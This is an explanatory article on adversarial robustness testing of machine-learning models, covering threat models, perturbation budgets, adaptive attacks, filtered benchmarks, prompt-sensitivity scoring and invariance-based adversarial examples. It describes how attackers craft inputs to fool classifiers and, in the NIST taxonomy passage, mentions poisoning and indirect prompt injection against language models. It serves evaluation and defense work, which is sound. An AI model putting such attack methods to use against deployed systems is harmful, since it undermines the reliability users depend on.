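# Adversarial robustness evaluation: how AI models are tested on altered inputs, and why the results can mislead

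## What a robustness test measures

Robustness evaluation tests whether a machine-learning model still gives right answers when its inputs change. Developers usually report a model's accuracy on test items from the same source as its training data. A robustness test instead uses inputs that differ, by accident or by design, from both the training data and ordinary test data. In adversarial robustness evaluation, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong output.

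*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. The changes made to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice.

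*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists three common reasons to run these tests. The most obvious is security: a malware author gains if a filter classifies a malicious file as harmless, and will look for ways to make that happen. Testers may also care about worst-case reliability, even without an attacker. If a determined opponent cannot make a car's vision system fail, chance conditions on the road are unlikely to do so either. And some researchers want to compare models with people. The paper calls the gap in robustness between the two "astonishingly large", because small perturbations could reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing, though it notes that people who see an image only briefly also fall for some adversarial examples. The purpose affects the design, so a test of a spam filter whose attackers have no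 direct access to the model will look quite different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car.

### Four kinds of non-standard data

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on the main kinds of non-standard data. ImageNet is a large set of labeled photographs.

- **Random corruption.** The tester degrades ordinary images with noise, blur, simulated fog or snow, or heavy JPEG compression. Taori and colleagues used 38 such corruptions.
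- **Natural change of source.** Nobody edits the images, but they come from somewhere new. ImageNetV2 is a second test set that another team collected to reproduce the original one. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes.
- **Selection by failure.** To build ImageNet-A, its makers downloaded labeled photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept those that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.
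- **Search.** For each test image, a program computes a perturbation, a change made to the input in order to mislead the model, and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's error.

The categories overlap somewhat. Taori and colleagues also scored models on the worst frame from a group of near-identical video frames, which is a search, but only among images that a camera recorded.

Robustness tests differ mainly in how much the test items depend on the model under test. A set of foggy or newly collected photographs is the same for every model, and nobody chose the items to target any model's weaknesses. ImageNet-A targets the weaknesses of one network, but all other models are tested on the same images. A search for inputs that cause errors usually starts afresh with each model, so its result depends on the searcher's skill as well as on the model.

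### Threat models

An attacker with no restrictions could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the changed answer as a success. The threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, rules this out. A defense is any training method, filter or other measure meant to make a model resist attacks, and Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

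An attacker may seek any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In some fields, mainly one direction of error matters. The maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs passing as harmless than about an attacker getting a harmless program flagged.

Most studies of images limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the test allows under a stated measure of size. Two common measures are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single input value, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

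An ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget permit different changes to an image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, which researchers commonly scale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Changing them all by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change only one pixel, from black to fully white (an ℓ2 size of 1.73), which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

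A robustness claim therefore holds only under the measure its makers stated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1.5. An attack that defeats it with changes of under 0.1 in ℓ∞ size reveals something useful about the system but does not disprove the claim, because such changes to an image of 3,072 numbers can reach an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. Some budgets are also too large for a meaningful test. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

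Limiting the size of the change is convenient because the limit is exact, although Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not perfectly match real-world threats. It hardly applies to malware detection, where an attacker can rewrite as much of a program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

Robustness tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, while in a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

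Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the model is hidden. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for ciphers in 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

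This principle leads to the demand for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they are meant to defeat. Existing attacks were tuned to earlier defenses, and a new defense may stop them for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In gradient masking, for example, a defense makes gradients (the directions in which small input changes raise the model's error fastest) useless to the attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 study of why models leak training data, cites their checklist to explain its choice of attacks.

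NIST is revising the standard vocabulary. It published a draft on November 9, 2026, which is open for public comment until December 18. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026) again classifies attacks by the type of model, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the 2025 edition, altering the inputs of a finished model to change its predictions is an "evasion" attack, while tampering with its training is "poisoning". That edition has separate headings for attacks on generative models, including direct prompting, in which the attacker is the user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. The new draft concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers, and NIST (2026) announced it with a new index of attacks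 on them. The draft uses "SI" instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains.

### Two formulas

With a threat model in place, robustness becomes a number that one could in principle calculate. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions. The first is the expected worst-case loss within a budget:

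$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an ordinary input with correct answer y, drawn from the data distribution 𝒳. The model is f, and 𝒟 is the chosen measure of perturbation size. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input, the formula takes the loss on the most damaging altered version x′ within the perturbation budget, then averages these losses over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs for which some permitted perturbation produces a wrong answer. Subtracting it from 1 gives the true robust accuracy.

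The second definition drops the budget and asks for the expected size of the smallest successful perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\min\big\{\mathcal{D}(x,x') : x'\in A(x,y)\big\}\Big]$$

The set A contains every input that counts as a success for the attacker. In an untargeted attack, these are all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and in a targeted attack, they are all x′ for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A larger value means a more robust model. Researchers sometimes report the median instead of the mean.

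Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds that budget, so knowing this distance for every image gives the accuracy at every budget. A result at ε = 8/255 alone does not determine the accuracy at 4/255, and the model that does better at the first budget may do worse at the second. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of reporting a single budget for this reason. It calls robustness "a function, not a point" and proposes reporting whole curves under several measures of perturbation size.

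### Why average-case tests miss rare failures

Both formulas have a maximum or a minimum inside the average. Removing it and drawing altered inputs at random gives an average-case test, which needs only a few hundred or a few thousand samples but is very unlikely to detect rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A 95% chance would require about three billion trials.

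An attacker can choose changes deliberately instead of relying on random ones, and a small linear classifier shows how much difference this makes. The classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". One cat picture scores 0.5, so its margin, the distance to the wrong answer, is 0.5. The budget allows each number in the image to change by up to 8/255, about 0.031.

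The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by the full budget and raises every input that has a negative weight (ignoring the few pixels already too dark or too bright to move that far). Each change takes about 0.00031 off the score, which is nothing much, but all 3,072 of them push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from 0.5 to about −0.46 and the classifier answers "dog".

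Now let a tester shift each input by the same 8/255, up or down on the toss of a coin. The changes are exactly as large as before, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

To change the answer, the noise would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from its average. The probability of that is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹, so no feasible number of random trials would reveal the problem. An attacker can use up the margin with less than the full budget, by shifting each input about 4.2/255 in the right direction. This shift is the smallest successful perturbation for this picture, as defined by the second formula.

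This reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which showed that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In the example, the worst perturbation moves the score about 55 times as much as random noise does, and the ratio would be greater for a larger image.

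Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, and 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. They also argued that random noise does very little to prevent adversarial examples because its effects average out to zero, and ran a control experiment with a neural network trained on noisy digits. Without special training, the network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random shifts of the same size lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%. A network trained on random perturbations of the right size may therefore remain almost as vulnerable to the ones an attacker would choose.

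### What a failed attack leaves open

For the linear classifier, a tester can compute the worst perturbation exactly from the signs of the weights. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute for deep networks, so testers use the worst altered input they can find instead.

Testing with an attack can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it, as long as the altered inputs still deserve their original labels. If the attacker finds a permitted input that the model gets wrong, the weakness is real. If the attacker finds no such input, there may be none, or the search may have been too short, badly tuned or unsuited to the defense.

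If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then makes it misclassify 40 of those 90, its measured robust accuracy is 50%. The true robust accuracy on these images cannot be higher than 50%, because 40 working adversarial examples exist, but it could be as low as zero. If a second attack succeeds on 15 of the remaining 50 images, the measured figure drops to 35%, even if that attack fails on many images where the first succeeded, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Further attacks can only lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged.

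Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The second formula has the same bias because the smallest perturbation a tester finds is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if a defense first reported 99% accuracy under attack and later work reduced it to 80%, the figure to cite is 80%, and the original result was wrong.

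The same is true outside images. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical study of attacks that reword a text while keeping its meaning, treats a valid paraphrase that changes the model's answer as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability. According to the paper, failed attacks should be reported only with the search procedure that produced them. "No adversarial example found" means little unless the reader knows how many candidates the tester tried, how they were generated, and whether the search took account of the defense.

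## Tests on fixed sets of altered data

A fixed test set is the easiest way to measure robustness. Its makers assemble the unusual inputs once and publish them, and anyone can then run a model on them and compare its score with other models' scores. The meaning of the score depends on how the makers chose the items and how they decide whether an answer is right.

### Altered and newly collected photographs

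Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corrupted images, in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. The original labels still hold as long as the damage leaves the object recognizable. They scored a model by dividing its error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averaging the results. They divided by AlexNet's error so that the hardest corruptions would not dominate the average.

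Scores on sets of new photographs are harder to interpret, because a lower score might only mean that the new labels are worse. ObjectNet shares only 113 of its classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compared each model's scores on the two sets using only those classes. They also noted that one critic had found possible labeling problems in ObjectNet, though most of the drop in accuracy remained after he allowed for them. The evidence is clearer for ImageNetV2, because people classify its images about as accurately as the original ones. A model that does worse on them therefore has a weakness that people do not share.

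Raw accuracy on such a set confuses robustness with general skill. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on new ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To separate the two qualities, they defined effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted set beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

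$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. β gives the acc₂ that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models that had no special training for robustness. They converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line.

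Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually get 69% on the new images, and those with 90% usually get 80%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 69 = +6 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly, because a training method might reduce both standard and shifted accuracy yet leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between each specially trained model and its untreated counterpart. On one set of video frames, scored by the worst frame in each group, models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so a user would have done better with the untreated network.

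Taori and colleagues ran their 204 models under 213 test conditions. For the ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on or near the line fitted to the ordinary models.

Gains in robustness to synthetic changes carried over only weakly to new photographs. Among models that were specially trained or had extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05, close to zero. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted results on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions did, but training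 on those corruptions produced little effective robustness on the new photographs.

There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One method of altering the training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were mostly small. At best, it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A network trained on 300 million images showed no benefit (−0.23 points).

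These numbers are out of date, because they describe classifiers built by 2020 and today's multimodal models learn from far larger and more varied collections. The method is still useful. Testing a claim that a technique makes a model robust still requires comparing the model with ordinary ones that are equally accurate on unaltered inputs. The correlations also give a reason not to treat success on one kind of altered input as evidence about another.

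### Items kept because a model failed

ImageNet-A, the set filtered with a ResNet-50, produced a different pattern from the others. Models with lower clean accuracy than that network scored close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Among models with higher clean accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A, so the gap between the two scores shrank quickly as models improved. On ImageNetV2, whose images were not filtered by model failure, the initial gap was smaller but shrank slowly with later models.

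The same thing happened with text. Taori and colleagues describe Swag, a set of commonsense questions filtered against the models available at the time. When it was published in 2018, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, accepted only questions that existing models had failed to answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the top score rose from 8.3% at launch to 48.4% by February 2026. Some of that rise reflects real progress, but the starting score was low partly because of the filter.

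Building a test from the questions one model missed can make that model look far worse than an equally good one. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If a test maker keeps only the 200 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on them, while the second gets about 160 right and scores about 80%.

Independent errors are the extreme case. If the second model missed half of the questions that the first one missed, it would score 50% on the filtered set, and the apparent gap would shrink. Language models seem to share many errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday causal reasoning, found that even odd-looking mistakes on single questions recurred across models. When errors are shared, keeping only the questions that one model missed produces a test that is hard for most models, but it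 distorts the scores of that model and its close relatives most.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four tasks. They filtered the test questions with a procedure called AFLite. The tester partly trains a filtering model on the task and uses it to turn each question into a list of numbers. In each round, many simple classifiers learn to predict answers from these lists, each using a different random sample of the training data. If enough classifiers get a test question right, the procedure discards it as easy. The rounds continue until few questions are left to discard. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test set.

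Filtering with stronger models produced tests that were harder for all the models. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. With all scores within a range of roughly ten points, a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking, and the ranking changed from one filter to the next.

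When the filtering model and the tested model shared the same pretrained network, the tested model nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in ANLI, for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. In the two rounds aimed at a model called RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance. Its score therefore reflects how people chose the questions more than what the model could do.

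Filtering also raised the share of disputed questions. Five people had labeled each MNLI test item, and an item was accepted if at least three of them agreed. Labelers had agreed noticeably less on the items that a strong filter kept than on the ones it discarded. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the kept items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Their models were small by present standards (at most 1.5 billion parameters), but mislabeled items affect the scores of models of any size, because a right answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong.

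Keeping only the questions a model fails can therefore turn a source with few errors into a test with many. For example, if 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 980, the filter keeps 98 real failures and all 20 faulty questions. The share of bad keys rises from 2% to 17%. Something similar may have happened in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which reviewers found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They had picked questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the proportion may not hold for the whole exam.

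Newer benchmarks often use a milder filter. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematical questions for which a submission was accepted if at most three of five current models solved it. This spreads the disadvantage across the five models and leaves some questions that most of them can answer.

Filtering can also do the opposite and keep only items that models answer correctly. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models still answer correctly about species and landmarks when the question's form changes. To avoid mistaking ignorance for instability, the test includes only facts that models from four families had all answered correctly in text, which left 21,355 of 205,194 candidates. That is sensible for the purpose, but the result applies only to the best-known tenth of the facts, and models may well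 be less stable on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a distinction from software engineering between tests for finding faults and tests for estimating how reliably a system will work for particular users. A representative sample of real use may reveal fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence about reliability. A set of inputs chosen because models failed on them is a fault-finding test, so its percentage score does not estimate how often the model will fail in practice.

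### Reworded and renumbered questions

Tests of language models often keep the task the same and change how the question looks. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. Every set required the same reasoning steps as the original questions.

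The researchers tested 25 models. Scores varied across the altered sets, and the best and worst differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered sets. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

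Not all of this evidence is equally strong. The spread between sets looks dramatic, but ordinary chance could produce it. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. The figure is lower if the model's errors are concentrated in a few templates, but gaps of 12 and 15 points are no sign of unusual fragility. They are what one would expect from a model that gets about one question in five wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues are still right that a model which had fully mastered a template would solve every version of it.

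The drop from the original questions is harder to explain by chance. All 25 models faced the same 100 originals, so the count of 21 would mean little if those versions happened to be slightly easier. But Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges, and the drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8b. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data of some models, which would explain why the drop differs so much between models.

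Irrelevant information still causes errors, at least on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. When the models did not have to explain their answers, accuracy was 55% on the ordinary versions and 44% on versions with a red herring. Over five repeated rounds, the answers were about equally stable in both conditions (0.860 and 0.867 on a scale where 1 means the answer never changed), so a tester who checked only whether answers stayed the same would have missed the drop in accuracy.

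The broad conclusion about reasoning looks weaker now. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), mention AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which is hard to describe as imitation of grade-school solutions. Sensitivity to small changes also doesn't distinguish models from people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* changed single words in simple causal problems so that the right answer changed too, and both people and models were thrown off, often in similar ways. People who got a question wrong the first time were also much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, so inattention cannot fully explain their mistakes.

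### Instability that comes from the scoring

When a test changes something other than the problem, such as the instruction or answer format, it can be hard to tell how much of the instability in the results comes from the scoring. Many researchers have treated sensitivity to such wording as a basic weakness of language models, and *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a dataset of slightly modified prompts to study it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how much the scoring contributed.

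Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The usual scoring of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without using a written answer. Scoring of free text often relies on fixed rules for extracting and matching the answer, and these can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. The study compared such methods with a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and used to determine whether the two answers mean the same thing.

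On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that range cannot have such a small standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent under the judge, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that both templates put the models in the same order.

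For MATH, a set of competition problems, a judge was unnecessary. The existing scoring program already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as steady as the judge's (0.96 for both). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, switching to the judge raised the correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their rankings were still quite unstable.

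Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions and changed with at least one template for the other 27%. The models ran without random sampling, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the changes. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that wording hardly matters. Wording does have little effect on average accuracy, because questions lost under one template are largely offset by questions gained under another, but it affects which questions a model answers correctly. On GPQA Diamond, the verdict was constant for only 52% of the questions, so Gemma-2 cannot have answered more than 52% correctly under every wording.

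The average and the worst case support different conclusions from the same data. Someone choosing between two models for everyday use can probably ignore the template if the scoring is sound. But the template matters if an opponent can pick the wording, and results from 12 templates that weren't written to mislead give only a generous upper bound on how well a model would perform against such an opponent.

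A model can be too stable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests models that stand in for human respondents in surveys. On one set of questions about values, people gave matching answers to differently worded versions about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models always did. A model meant to predict what people will say should reproduce some of their inconsistency, so the perfect scores count as errors.

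### Consistency over repeated tries

In most of these tests, a model answers each question only once. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers released on November 24, 2026, instead tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

To build Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues collected AI failures that people had shared on social media and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow categories. They then wrote new seed questions that should be easy for people without special knowledge. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The final exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same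 logic (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The strict score credits a model for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four tries. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a low of 80.5% and a high of 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

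A family requires 16 correct answers. If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of single answers right would succeed on only about 61% of families, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The leading models succeeded on 86%, so their errors must cluster in certain families. Although 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, that is the chance of five independent successes in a row, so it doesn't explain the score on families of 16.

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra give a rough estimate of how clustered its errors were. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, which works out to an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16. Since it failed only 7.6% of the families, each failed family contained about 4.6 wrong answers on average (0.35 / 0.076).

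Asking a question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce a 3% error rate to about 0.3% if errors were independent, but it helps far less when the model keeps getting the same questions wrong. Clustered errors are easier to locate and study, though. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and the largest group involved misjudged positions, directions and paths. Extra reasoning time helped much less on images than on text.

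Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8%, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. This comparison needs some care because the selection of questions affected both scores. At least one model on the panel had to get each seed question wrong, and the final set kept only seeds that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The human figure also covers single attempts at seed questions, so it is not comparable to the 86% for complete families.

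Selection may also have affected the ranking of developers. The panel had two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, and the two best single-try scores on the finished exam belong to OpenAI models. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that models related to the filtering models could be at a disadvantage, although the rule here was much milder than AFLite (one mistake by any model was enough) and the variants weaken its effect further. OpenAI's models may simply be better at these tasks.

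Google has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train on those. This guards against the kind of leak that Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected in GSM8K, but the exam is still not a search for each new model's weaknesses. A published list of attack prompts has the same limitation, because the prompts stay the same whatever defense a developer adds.

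## Human checks of whether altered inputs keep their meaning

A stability test assumes that the alteration does not change the right answer, and the tester usually marks the model against the original label. If the alteration does change the right answer, that label is wrong, and a model loses a point for giving the new right answer but gains one for repeating the old answer.

Replacing a single word can change a passage's correct label even when its meaning stays the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern English and Early Modern English, the language of Shakespeare's time. An attack takes the passage "Why do you weep?", which is labeled Modern, and replaces "why" with "wherefore", a synonym that was much more common centuries ago. The correct label is now arguably Early Modern.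 If one model changes its answer from Modern to Early Modern and another keeps it, a tester using the old label will record a successful attack on the first model and robustness in the second. If the correct label did change, the first model was right both times and the second only once. A check on meaning alone would miss this problem, because the swap preserved the meaning.

Real attacks can change the meaning of the input. One program changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output went from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, even though the altered phrase is arguably negative.

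### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the changes that models miss. Let 𝒪(x) be the label people give to an input x, and let f be a model that classifies x correctly. An altered input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if people can still assign it to a class and

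$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{D}(x^*,x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here, a change within the budget changes the input's right answer, but the model still gives the old one. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's answer changes, and the tester assumes the right answer stays the same.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models resisted large perturbations. Their program took a digit and looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. It then moved the original toward that image within a budget that limited either the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 measure) or the change to each pixel (ℓ∞, with pixel values between 0 and 1). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

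Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit. Rater error was negligible, since all raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The last two columns cover only the images whose label changed.

| Limit on the machine-made change | Label changed, according to people | Undefended model agreed with people | Five defended models agreed with people |
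|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 55 of 100 | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The samples are small, and several of the defenses were built for other perturbation budgets. But the pattern recurred when the researchers trained a series of models against increasing budgets. Models that had learned to ignore larger perturbations recognized the new digit less often.

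One of the tested models had a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer on a given input. The guarantee covered 87% of test images at ε = 0.4. On the 100 machine-made images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, and its answer matched people's 63% of the time. People saw a new digit in 37 of these images, so that match rate is expected from a model that almost never changes its answer. On the handmade images, people saw a new digit 88% of the time, and the model's answer matched theirs only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the original answer is wrong for images in which people see a new digit.

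Ordinary test digits do not reveal whether a model relies on features that have little to do with a digit's identity. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives large perturbations, so a model can rely on it and score well.

A better measure of perturbation size would help, but it is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any ℓ2 limit that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple. An ideal measure would place every image closer to the other images of its class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify every image correctly by taking one labeled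 example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

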